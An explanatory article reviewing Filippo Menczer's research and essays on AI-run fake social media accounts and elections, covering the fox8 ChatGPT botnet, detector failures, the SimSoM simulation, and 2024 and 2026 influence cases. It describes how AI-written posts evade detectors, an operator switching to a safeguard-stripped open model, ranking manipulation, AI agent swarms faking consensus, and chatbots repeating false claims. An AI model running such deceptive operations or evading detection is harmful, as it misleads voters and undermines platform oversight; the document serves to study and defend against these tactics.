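# Filippo Menczer on generative AI and election manipulation in 2024

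## What did Filippo Menczer say about AI and the 2024 elections?

Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, argued around the 2024 elections that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) had made believable fake social media accounts cheap to run and hard to detect. He set out the full argument for general readers in *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* (Menczer, 2024), published on 8 October 2024, four weeks before the US presidential vote. He described online campaigns by several governments, explained how AI helps those who run such campaigns, and asked platforms to moderate more. He also wrote that it was unclear whether online campaigns can sway an election.

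### Background and terms

Menczer has a first degree in physics from Sapienza University of Rome and a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from the University of California, San Diego. He and his team launched the Observatory on Social Media, an Indiana University research center, in May 2016 as a data hub for studying trends online, according to an early interview in MeriTalk. He has directed it since 2019, according to his author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. One of its first tools was BotOrNot, later called Botometer, which estimates whether a person or a program runs a Twitter account. His group used Botometer to study the 2016 US presidential election and concluded that automated accounts played a key part in spreading articles from low-credibility sources.

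Some of his older research helps explain why he worries about accounts in particular. In 2007 he and the security researcher Markus Jakobsson published experiments in which phishing messages that exploited information about the recipients' friends succeeded more than 70% of the time. His group also modeled how posts compete for limited attention, an idea that returns in his 2024 essay. One paper from this work suggested that information overload alone could explain why fake news goes viral on Facebook as readily as legitimate news, but the authors later found an error in the analysis and retracted it. The retraction is relevant because part of his 2024 argument also rests on a model.

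Several terms recur in his comments on the subject. A *social bot* is a social media account controlled at least partly by software, and a *botnet* is a group of social bots with a single operator. An *inauthentic account* misrepresents who runs it, whether software or a person does the posting, so the term covers a paid employee's account posing as an Ohio voter but not a bot that openly posts weather reports. *Coordinated inauthentic behavior* means accounts acting together while hiding that they are under common control. An *influence operation* is an organized effort to shift the opinions or behavior of a target population, and it is foreign when another state is behind it. A *large language model* (LLM) is a generative AI system for text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A *deepfake* is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something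 they did not. A *false positive* occurs when a detector wrongly labels a human account as automated or human text as AI-made.

Menczer began 2024 with a weaker tool for detecting bots than he had in 2016. X, formerly Twitter, had ended free data access for researchers, which disabled the original Botometer site. On 21 February 2024, the Observatory on Social Media relaunched the tool as Botometer X, which it described as having minimal functionality compared with the original.

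### The public record, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, well before the election year, Menczer, Crandall and colleagues (2023) wrote about the problem in *Addressing the harms of AI-generated inauthentic content*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

A few weeks later, the press took notice of fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Menczer and his colleague Kai-Cheng Yang had found it by searching for a stock phrase that ChatGPT produces when it refuses a request. The bots promoted cryptocurrency websites and did not appear to be aimed at elections. It was the journalist Hendrix (2023) who linked the discovery to the votes due in several democracies in 2024, warning in *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT* that time for new policies was running out.

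Menczer told Wired in August 2023 that the fox8 botnet "tricks both the platform and the users," according to Protos' *X users manipulated by ChatGPT bots to visit malicious crypto sites*, which relayed his remarks. He added that governments interested in disinformation were probably already developing similar tools. The conjecture was reasonable, but fox8 was not evidence for it. According to the Observatory on Social Media's 21 August post, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the story was covered by Wired, Business Insider, Mashable and the New York Post, and plagiarized "news websites" already carried versions of the articles probably summarized by ChatGPT. The finished paper, by Yang and Menczer (2024), came out on 29 May 2024.

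The Conversation published the essay on foreign operations that October, and other outlets, including Ars Technica and the Kiowa County Press, reprinted it. It is the only text in this record where Menczer makes the whole case in his own words and connects it to the US election.

After the vote, Menczer gave two talks under nearly the same title, "AI and Social Media Manipulation: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly". The first was at the annual event of ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scientists and scholars in North America. ISSNAF summarized the talk in *AI and Social media manipulation* (2024), a page dated 14 November. According to the summary, AI can help find fake accounts and support fact-checking, but bad actors use it to create convincing profiles and spread disinformation at scale, and detection methods struggle to keep up. Because the wording is ISSNAF's, it is weak evidence of how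 strongly Menczer made any of these points.

The other talk, a seminar at Stanford on 4 February 2025, is more precisely documented. The abstract in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI and Social Media Manipulation* (2025) first says that AI can detect inauthentic accounts and coordinated operations, and that LLMs can help rate the reliability of sources. It then warns that fact-checks written by an LLM can in some cases leave people worse at telling true news from false. Among the harms, it lists cheap, credible fake profiles and content, which allow an operator to enter and manipulate vulnerable communities, and it refers to the "near-impossibility of detecting AI-generated content".

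The host's summary of the November lecture ends with a call for better detection systems, which seems to conflict with that phrase. The two can both hold if detecting accounts is treated separately from detecting machine-written text. Menczer's lab works mainly on accounts, looking for signs that several share an operator, and he has been more hopeful about that than about tools that classify individual posts as human or machine-written.

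He has since turned to groups of AI agents that act together. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report* for 2025–2026, he coauthored a *Science* article with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and others on how malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy. In a February 2026 essay on the same theme, republished by Stuff (2026), he calls fox8 "only the tip of the iceberg" and says it was caught because its coders were sloppy.

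### The argument of the October 2024 essay

The essay is short and moves quickly between news, research findings and policy. Laid out in order, its argument has five steps.

1. **Several states run influence operations aimed at Americans.** Menczer names Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and adds that other nations do it too. He calls Russia, China and Iran adversaries and makes a point of saying that they are not the only governments involved. Their means include social bots, influencers, media companies and generative AI.
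2. **AI lowers the cost of believable accounts.** An operator can use it to create and manage the accounts, to converse with people nonstop, and to write harmful but engaging posts on a wide scale.
3. **Detectors fail.** The best available tools for recognizing LLM text cannot tell AI-run bots from human accounts "in the wild", that is, on a real platform as opposed to a test set.
4. **Infiltration and flooding degrade what people see.** *Infiltration* means getting real users in a target community to follow inauthentic accounts. *Flooding* means posting at very high volume to crowd out other content. In a computer simulation by his group, infiltration did the most damage of the tactics tested.
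5. **Platforms should therefore moderate more.** They should make fake accounts harder to create, and might ask for proof of accuracy or *provenance* (evidence of where content came from and who or what made it) before a post reaches a large audience.

Step 3 concerns only tools that examine text. Earlier in the same essay, Menczer describes methods that don't judge whether a machine wrote the text and instead look for signs that accounts are working together. Such accounts may post at the same moments, boost the same people, spread the same links, pictures or hashtags, or go through nearly the same series of steps. Those methods work at least some of the time, and Yang and Menczer report in their abstract that coordination patterns expose the fox8 accounts. So the essay shows that one obvious way of catching AI-run accounts had failed, not that such accounts are undetectable in general.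 It leaves open how long the other methods will work against an operator who makes each account behave differently.

The steps also rest on different kinds of evidence, though the essay's brisk style makes this hard to see. Menczer's group directly observed coordinated manipulation on real platforms. They found accounts that posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times in a single day, and campaigns in which one account posted a message and others "liked" and "unliked" it hundreds of times in a short span. This is meant to exploit the ranking algorithm, which uses a burst of activity as a sign of engagement and may then show the post to more people. The operators can delete the posts afterwards, which removes much of the evidence.

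His group also has direct evidence of fake accounts that use AI. Besides fox8, this evidence includes 1,420 Twitter accounts with AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Yang, Singh and Menczer found in *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces* that such accounts spread scams and spam and amplified coordinated messages. In the essay, Menczer estimates that 10,000 or more similar accounts are active each day.

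Menczer does not connect either set of accounts to a government or to the 2024 vote. The fox8 operators were promoting cryptocurrency scams and fake news sites, and the accounts with generated faces were used for various activities, much of it fraud. He relies on others' reports for the claim that Russia, China, Iran and Israel ran campaigns with the help of generative AI, and presents no case of his own. The claim may well be right, but the essay only places it alongside his lab's findings. It does not show that the lab caught foreign states running AI botnets against American voters.

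### Fake accounts ahead of deepfakes

Much of the public worry before 2024 was about fabricated recordings and pictures. Four days before the year began, Fortune (2023) published a report that devoted a section to deepfakes and quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who said, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." Etzioni admitted he had no proof and hoped he was wrong. The danger described in the report was that voters would believe convincing fakes made in seconds.

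Menczer emphasizes fake accounts more than deepfakes. His October essay does not use the word "deepfake", and it mentions AI-generated pictures mainly as profile photos, which make an account look as if a person owns it. The abstract of his Stanford talk mentions "much-discussed deepfakes" once before turning to fake profiles.

Deepfakes and fake accounts work differently. A deepfake makes a false claim about a particular person, and that person, a journalist or a fact-checker can rebut it. A fake account with a few thousand real followers need not say anything false. It can repost true stories selectively, pick fights, or make a fringe opinion look common, and it can keep doing so day after day. Checking individual claims does little against it. If Menczer is right that fake accounts are the greater danger, labels on AI-made video would not address most of the problem, and a shortage of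 famous deepfakes in 2024 would be weak evidence against his view.

This emphasis has a drawback. Deepfakes that matter tend to become public, so researchers can count them after an election and argue about the total. Good fake accounts are, by Menczer's own description, hard to find, so an observer who finds few of them cannot easily tell whether there were few or they were well made. The "tip of the iceberg" remark about fox8 has the same problem. It was a sensible inference from a botnet exposed by carelessness, but it does not indicate how many others went undetected.

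### The effect on elections

Menczer is more cautious than his essay's title might suggest, writing that it is "unclear" whether influence campaigns can sway election outcomes. He says their consequences are hard to evaluate, partly because the data are difficult to collect. The experiment that would settle the question also raises ethical problems, because it would involve deliberately manipulating some online communities and comparing them with others.

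Instead of an answer, he offers a study of vulnerability. His simulation estimates how far an attacker could lower the average quality of the information that users see. That is a meaningful measure and a reasonable concern, but it doesn't show an effect on the election. For that, enough people in the right places would have to notice the worse content, believe it or be discouraged by it, and then change whether or how they voted. Neither the essay nor the abstract for his Stanford talk includes a claim about any of those steps, though he gave the talk three months after the election, when people would have been receptive to a claim that AI had decided the result.

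Menczer's case for more moderation therefore can't rely on proof that an election was ever swung. He argues that the harm comes earlier, because attention is limited and an operation that fills people's feeds makes authentic voices less visible. He considers this itself a form of censorship. Someone who accepts that argument can support his proposals while doubting that bots have ever changed a result. But the essay does not demonstrate a harm to voters, which some people would require before platforms restrict posting.

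## Does generative AI make fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to detect?

Menczer's evidence for both claims comes mainly from his lab's two studies of Twitter, one of the fox8 botnet and one of accounts with AI-generated faces. The studies show fairly convincingly that AI-written posts can get past detectors that judge one account at a time, but they include almost no evidence about cost. Later researchers have estimated some of the costs, mostly for writing the posts and not for the accounts themselves.

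### How the lab found fox8

For the Observatory on Social Media's 2023 preprint, Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer searched tweets posted between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023 for the refusal phrase "as an ai language model". They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts were probably not bots. When they checked 100 of them by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's output. The rest looked like bots that used an LLM to write.

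Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, but all three were registered within two days in February 2023, shared an IP address, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer then collected the 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them.

The count of 1,140 accounts is probably a minimum, because every account that Yang and Menczer list as part of fox8 had apparently posted the phrase at least once. Their comparison group is the 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase but did not belong to fox8, and the two groups add up to exactly the 9,112 accounts that had posted it. The list would therefore miss any member of the botnet that never posted the phrase.

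The bots followed and replied to one another and posted selfies taken from other websites. Their most common hashtags were about cryptocurrency, as were most of the outside accounts they promoted. Yang and Menczer also sorted 1,205 tweets whose wording showed that ChatGPT had written them, and 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. They warn against concluding that the botnet mostly spread abuse, because harmful requests are the most likely to trigger a refusal.

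Menczer later described the botnet in stronger terms. In his February 2026 essay, *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, he writes that the bots "tricked" X's recommendation algorithm into amplifying their posts and gained significant numbers of followers. In the preprint, the average fox8 account has 74 followers, about 14 of them from inside the botnet. That leaves about 60 outside followers per account, some of which may also have been bots. The total across 1,140 accounts is almost 69,000 outside followers, but anyone who followed several bots is counted several times.

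Neither the preprint nor the abstract that Yang and Menczer published in 2024 includes data on views or ranking. The bots' replies and retweets would have raised the engagement counts on each other's posts, which may be what the essay means about the algorithm. It is unknown whether X then showed those posts to more people.

### The detection tests

Yang and Menczer tried three detection tools. Botometer, their lab's own, scores an account from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and connections. With the cutoff at 2.5, its recall (the share of actual bots that it catches) was close to zero. This isn't very surprising, since the lab had trained that version before ChatGPT came out. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, also failed. It gave a near-zero probability of being AI-written even to tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI.

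OpenAI's own text classifier showed more promise. Yang and Menczer ran it on individual tweets and averaged the scores for each account. On a scale of 0 to 100, the fox8 bots averaged 57.7 and a group of 1,140 human accounts averaged 48.6. The best cutoff between them, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

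The score runs from 0 to 1, so 0.84 is respectable. But it is slightly inflated, because Yang and Menczer chose the cutoff using the same accounts they used to calculate the score.

Yang and Menczer then applied this cutoff to random accounts from May 2023. Of 1,986 accounts with at least one usable English tweet, the classifier flagged 815, or 41%. When they examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Many had one or two very short tweets. The words "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

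The rarity of bots explains why these two results seem to conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 1,986 accounts were AI-run bots and that the classifier caught all of them. Then about 20 of the 815 flags would be right and 795 would be false positives, a precision of 2.5%. The classifier would be wrongly flagging about 40% of humans. On a sample that is half bots, as in the lab test, the same error rate would give a precision of 71% and an F1 of 0.83, almost exactly what Yang and Menczer got. Nobody knows the true share of bots in the random sample, but even if it were 10% and the classifier caught them all, about three out of four flags would be wrong.

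### Newer tests of AI-written posts

In the October 2024 essay, Menczer wrote that "current" detectors could not distinguish AI-run bots from people, but the tests he relied on were about 17 months old. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) ran a larger test in *When Detection Fails*. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, some with ordinary LLMs and some with versions further trained on real tweets. Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, show how much the extra training affects detection. All figures are the share of posts classified correctly, and guessing would give about 50%.

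| Who or what judged the posts | Ordinary GPT-4o | Customized GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The results in the left column are more encouraging than Menczer's sentence suggests. GPTZero, which had been useless on fox8, did well when the operator hadn't customized the model. Against a customized model, it did no better than chance. The 71.6% accuracy is also optimistic, because it assumes that the defender has plenty of text from the operator's private model. When Dawkins and colleagues trained the classifier on text from closely related models instead, accuracy fell further. Their test sets were also half human and half AI, so these results don't account for the added difficulty of detecting bots when they are rare.

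Other researchers have used LLMs as detectors. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) reports accuracies between 67% and 81% on three standard collections of bot and human accounts. A specialized tool, BotBuster, beat the LLM on each. This is weak evidence about AI-run accounts, since all three collections predate ChatGPT and the LLMs were small by current standards. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines text with profile data and behavior. One of its measures is how far software can compress the record of an account's actions, because scripted accounts tend to repeat themselves.

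Some operators still leave signs of AI use in their text, the mistake that exposed fox8. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines texts from a pro-Russian influence operation that works largely through news-style websites, and finds leaked prompts and repeated passages that point to AI generation.

### Finding the group instead of the account

The fox8 accounts were much easier to recognize as a group than one at a time. An operator can have ChatGPT word every post differently, but the accounts still have to promote the same thing, which for fox8 meant linking to three obscure websites. Menczer argues more generally in the 2026 essay that even when AI agents look different, their common objectives often leave patterns in their timing, their connections and the stories they push.

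Yang and Menczer did not, however, measure how well a coordination detector would do on fox8. They had also used the shared links to assemble their list of accounts, so finding those links among the accounts does not test the method. They caution that signals that identify this botnet may not identify others.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on about a million messages they collected from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They inserted AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 fake channels each, so they knew exactly which channels a detector should find. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked well on campaigns that left the relevant trace, but did roughly no better than chance on campaigns that didn't. This matters for Menczer's argument because his lab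 relies on signals such as shared links and synchronized posting.

A detector that compares the meaning of posts did far better. It found every campaign that pushed its message often, including those that mixed English and Russian. It did poorly on campaigns that pushed their message less often, where an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones, including 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels but 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

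The broader pattern probably applies to X, but these exact rates won't, because accounts there behave differently from Telegram channels and the campaigns were invented. A campaign that posts less also presumably reaches fewer people, which is a drawback for its operator.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the exercise in a simulated Telegram where AI agents wrote everything, and all the detectors failed. The ordinary channels resembled one another so closely (about 40 times as much as real ones, by the detector's measure) that a campaign no longer stood out. If real users have AI do more of their writing, detection on real platforms could get harder for the same reason.

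### Accounts with AI-generated faces

In the lab's other study, Yang and colleagues looked for accounts using faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. They collected 1,420 accounts between November 2022 and January 2024, starting partly from a Twitter user's tips. To confirm that a face was artificial, they checked for visual defects (such as earrings that blend into the ear), names that didn't match the face, and signs of coordination with other accounts.

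The largest group, 1,066 accounts, retweeted the same set of accounts, including Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr., Fox News, the official account of the US president and an anime distributor. This is the closest either study comes to politics, but Yang and colleagues say the motive is unclear.

Artificial faces did little to hide crude behavior. BotometerLite, a simpler version of Botometer, labeled 75.2% of the 1,420 accounts with such faces as likely bots, whereas the full tool flagged almost none of the fox8 accounts. By December 2023, Twitter had suspended all of the 1,066 accounts but only 14.9% of the others. Fox8 apparently fooled Botometer because its activity was varied and conversational.

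To estimate how common such accounts were, Yang and colleagues used a quirk of GANs, which place the eyes at the same coordinates in every picture. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 254,275 users from a random sample of tweets posted on 1 June 2023.
2. Software located the eyes in each profile picture and measured their distance from the usual GAN position. This left 1,181 candidates, most of them probably real photos that happened to line up.
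3. Two of the authors judged every candidate separately. They agreed that 54 were "highly likely" to be GAN faces and that 113 were at least "likely", which is 0.021% and 0.044% of the sample.
4. They applied those percentages to the 40.2 million accounts that other researchers had counted tweeting on 21 September 2022. The result was 8,537 to 17,864 accounts a day, or roughly 9,000 to 18,000.

The October 2024 essay's "at least 10,000" is a fair rounding of this range, although the stricter count supports only about 8,500. Both ends of the range are lower bounds, because the method misses stretched or tilted pictures and faces from newer generators. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) provide independent support for the order of magnitude in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*. They used a different method on nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found that 0.052% were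 AI-generated.

Menczer's essay, however, wrongly dates the estimate to before Musk's deep cuts to the platform's trust and safety teams. Musk took over in late October 2022 and began mass layoffs within days. The sample that produced the percentages dates from seven months after the takeover, and only the total number of users comes from before it. The estimate therefore cannot serve as a baseline for judging whether the cuts made things worse.

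The estimate is also dated. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes how cheap or free tools such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion later let anyone make pictures from a written description. These tools use a different technique, and the eye test doesn't work on their output.

### What a fake account costs

Neither of the lab's studies measures what an operator spends. In the fox8 preprint, Yang and Menczer support the point about cost by citing other work and the low price of access to OpenAI's models. Some of their findings suggest that AI left much of the operator's spending unchanged. Most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, while the websites they promoted were new, so the operator may well have bought or taken over existing accounts. The selfies came from real people, and ChatGPT supplied only the text. In the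 face study, only 55 of the 1,420 accounts had paid for Twitter's blue checkmark, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the fee may have put operators off.

The best cost figure in the later research comes from Dawkins and colleagues, who customized each of their models for between 3 cents and $26, which almost anyone could afford. Each model took 10 minutes to 3 hours. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes from tests of small models that fully automated production of influence content is already feasible, though the consistent way the AI personas express themselves may help defenders. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computing power an AI would need to reproduce past disinformation campaigns. It treats a campaign as a series of generated posts, so the estimate leaves out the accounts that would publish them.

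*Puppets or partners* (2026) argues most directly that generative AI makes influence campaigns cheaper. Troll farms had to pay for salaries, infrastructure and supervision, whereas an operator with a working system can now generate thousands of distinct messages for almost nothing. But the paper is about real volunteers who post AI-written messages, which avoids the expense of fake accounts. It also provides no measurements to support its argument.

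Menczer's statement that AI makes it "much easier and cheaper" to create and manage believable accounts is therefore well supported for writing posts and probably for holding conversations. An operator also has to obtain accounts, keep the platform from suspending them and win real followers. These tasks probably make up most of the remaining cost, since text is nearly free, but none of these studies includes a price for them.

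## Can fake accounts change what people see, and did AI affect the 2024 elections?

Those cost studies don't include the cost of winning real followers. That step matters most in SimSoM, the simulation behind Menczer's October 2024 essay, where fake accounts can fill more than half of a community's feeds if enough people follow them. Foreign governments and others did use AI around the 2024 elections, but nobody has shown that it won them an audience on that scale or changed a result.

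### How SimSoM works

Menczer and three co-authors describe the model in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024). They took a real follower network from June 2017 Twitter data and trimmed it to 10,006 accounts, each following an average of about 180 others. Every account had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one low-quality source, so the simulated community consists of active users with some susceptibility to bad information. They then added about 500 fake accounts.

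Each user's feed holds only the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow. When a user acts, they are equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from their feed. Either way, the post enters their followers' feeds and pushes older posts out.

Every post has a quality and an appeal, both between 0 and 1. Quality stands for things like accuracy and originality, while appeal makes people more likely to share a post. For real users' posts, the formulas in the paper give an average quality of about 0.9 and an average appeal of about 0.17, and the two are unrelated. Posts that start with fake accounts always have a quality of zero. The probability that a user who reshares something will pick post m is

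P(m) = (a × e × r for post m) / (sum of a × e × r over all posts in the feed)

where a is appeal, e is engagement (how many times the accounts this user follows have shared the post) and r is recency, which shrinks as the post ages. Quality does not appear in the formula, so simulated users never hold back from sharing a post because it is false.

The attacker has three settings:

- *Infiltration* is the probability that any given real user follows any given fake account. At zero, the fake accounts have no audience and do no harm.
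- *Deception* is the probability that a fake account's post has the maximum appeal of 1, about six times the average for a real user's post.
- *Flooding* is the number of times a fake account shares each post, which inflates its engagement. In a feed of 15 otherwise equal posts, one with an engagement of 64 has an 82% chance of being the one a user reshares, compared with 7% if its engagement were 1 like the others'.

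### Where the essay's percentages come from

In the October essay, Menczer writes that infiltration lowers the average quality of content by more than 50%, and that flooding the network with "low-quality yet appealing content" can increase the loss to 70%. Both figures match the paper's results, but only at the highest settings Truong and colleagues tried.

| Infiltration | Flooding | Deception | Quality left, compared with no fake accounts |
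| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | none | none | less than 50% |
| 1% | 64 | none | less than 70% |
| 1% | none | maximum | about 70% |
| 10% | 64 | none | 40% |
| 10% | none | maximum | 40% |
| 10% | 64 | maximum | 30% |

The 70% loss requires all three tactics at once. Infiltration and flooding without deception produce a 60% loss. The essay's word "appealing" covers deception, but a reader could easily think volume alone causes the extra loss.

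The essay also leaves out how much infiltration a 10% setting represents. The average real user would follow about 50 fake accounts alongside 180 real ones, so a single adversary would run more than a fifth of the accounts that user follows. Each fake account would have about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,000, whereas the average account in the fox8 botnet had about 60 followers from outside the botnet on all of Twitter.

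In SimSoM, "quality" mostly measures reach rather than the merit of content. Fake accounts' posts score zero, and the quality of real users' posts doesn't affect how they spread, so the remaining quality is roughly the share of posts in people's feeds that came from real users. A loss of more than 50% means fake accounts wrote more than half of the posts the average user sees.

The ranking of the tactics also deserves some caution. Truong and colleagues held infiltration at 1% when they tested flooding and deception, but tested infiltration itself at up to 10%. Infiltration might have looked less dominant if they had stopped at 3%. The other two tactics would still depend on it, since flooding accomplishes nothing without followers.

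One counterintuitive result is that fake accounts do more damage to the whole network when they attract followers at random than when they concentrate on popular users. Bad posts aimed at popular users collect in a few feeds, where they compete with one another and soon disappear, so most other people see fewer of them.

SimSoM doesn't model beliefs or votes. It also can't show how often real people follow fake accounts, because the researchers set the level of infiltration. Simulated users never unfollow or block anyone, and they see posts only from accounts they follow, whereas real platforms increasingly recommend posts from strangers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that the model reproduces a known pattern on Twitter, where false claims tend to set off larger chains of reshares than true ones. This gives some support to the mechanism but does little to confirm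 the size of the losses.

### What turned up in 2024

The clearest case of a state using AI to run accounts posing as Americans became public on 9 July 2024, when the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The bot farm's software used AI to help create personas, many of which posed as US residents. According to the department, an editor at the state broadcaster RT had organized the software's development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group that used it. X suspended the accounts. The department published sample posts but no measure of their effect.

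In October, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub described a botnet closer to the one Menczer had in mind, in a report called *Digital Yard Signs*. At least 686 accounts on X had posted more than 130,000 times since January, mostly replies supporting Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The operator, whom the researchers could not identify, had switched from OpenAI's models to Dolphin, a version of Meta's freely available Llama 3 with its safeguards removed. This fits Menczer's warning that open models let operators avoid an AI company's rules. But the accounts had few followers and drew little engagement, so the botnet did not infiltrate the network in SimSoM's sense. It did not flood the network either, since each account averaged less than one post a day.

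The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Thousands of New Hampshire voters heard it two days before the state's presidential primary in January, and it urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to commissioning the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won easily with write-in votes. Other widely seen fakes involved little secrecy. In July, Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and in August Trump posted AI-made pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift's fans supported him.

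US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was helping foreign governments improve and speed up parts of their influence operations but had not revolutionized them. A later study of one Russia-linked propaganda site is consistent with that assessment. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that the site published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, once it adopted AI tools. In a survey experiment, the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones, so AI let the operator publish more without losing persuasive power.

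### The skeptics and the problem of hidden use

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the fullest skeptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that a shortage of false content never held propagandists back. People already had far more of it than they could read, and those who consume a lot of it mostly seek it out because it suits their views. Realism adds less than one might expect, because a real photo with a false caption can mislead people just as well as a deepfake. Tailoring messages to individuals requires good data and a way to reach them, and it tends to work only slightly better than a good general message.

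Simon and Altay's broadest argument is that even well-funded campaigns persuade few voters in a major election, because most voters have settled loyalties and hear from many competing sources. They also worry that alarm about AI distracts from older threats to elections, including politicians who lie. As the "yet" in their title suggests, they leave room for AI's effects to grow as people use it more.

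In December 2024, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed the US campaign and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the predicted surge in AI deception had not happened, and that most false claims spread through ordinary text posts and through images or videos taken out of context. The AI pictures that spread tended to illustrate existing stories, such as the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets.

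Researchers could count only what they noticed, and good fake accounts are harder to notice than deepfakes. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how much AI text circulated in 2024, but a weaker reason to suspect a large effect on the vote. An operation has to reach a lot of people to change many votes, and it's harder to hide a large audience than to hide who wrote a post.

The skeptics' case counts less against Menczer, who did not predict a changed result, than against those who forecast a tsunami of deepfakes. In his own model, SimSoM, extra posts have little effect unless people follow the accounts, which supports one of the skeptics' points. Whether AI makes followers much easier to win remains in dispute. Menczer said in October 2024 that operators were already using AI to infiltrate people's networks, but the Clemson botnet is weak evidence for this because it had plenty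 of AI text and hardly any audience.

### From botnets to swarms

Menczer implies that the fake accounts of 2024 were primitive. In his February 2026 essay, he describes "swarms" of AI agents that pursue a shared goal with little supervision. Each agent could talk about games with a sports fan or current events with someone who follows the news, gain a follower, and adjust its style according to the likes and views it gets. Once inside a community, the agents would agree with one another in different words. People tend to believe what everyone around them seems to believe, so this apparent agreement, which he calls "synthetic consensus", could shift opinion even after fact-checkers debunk the individual claims. In one of his examples, a swarm fakes widespread, bipartisan opposition to a candidate.

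*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, an article Menczer wrote with Maria Ressa and others, lists dangers besides fake grassroots agreement, including mass harassment, efforts to discourage or mobilize small groups of voters, and contamination of the data that companies use to train AI.

The February essay supports the consensus argument with a simulation, apparently SimSoM, in which infiltration was by far the most effective tactic. But Truong and colleagues say they studied only how fake accounts suppress quality, not whether such accounts can push a community toward a particular opinion. For that they cite other models, in which a committed minority can quickly bring a whole group to its view. The idea therefore has some theoretical support, but Menczer's own simulation did not test it.

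He also writes that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that his group's evidence suggests these tactics are already in use. The evidence from his group in the essay is the fox8 cryptocurrency botnet, and the study of that botnet does not show agents adapting to an audience or persuading a community that everyone agreed.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national test after that essay. AI was far more visible than in 2024, most of all in advertising. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that most came from Republican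 campaigns. Many carried no label saying that AI had made them. But these were paid ads in domestic campaigns, a different problem from hidden fake accounts.

The most prominent foreign case came from Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russian operation known for staged videos. On 20 October it released two videos, probably made with AI, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how they spread. A month-old account with few followers posted them, and 15 accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, which had about 857,000 views within a day. By the next evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large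 ones.

The bots were present from the start, but the timing suggests the large accounts supplied most of the audience. Storm-1516 had tried much the same thing in 2024, with a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

AI also helped spread the story in a way that Menczer's two essays do not discuss. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim to people who asked about it. There was still little reliable reporting for them to draw on. The direct audience was probably small, since only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the election (cited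 in Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026).

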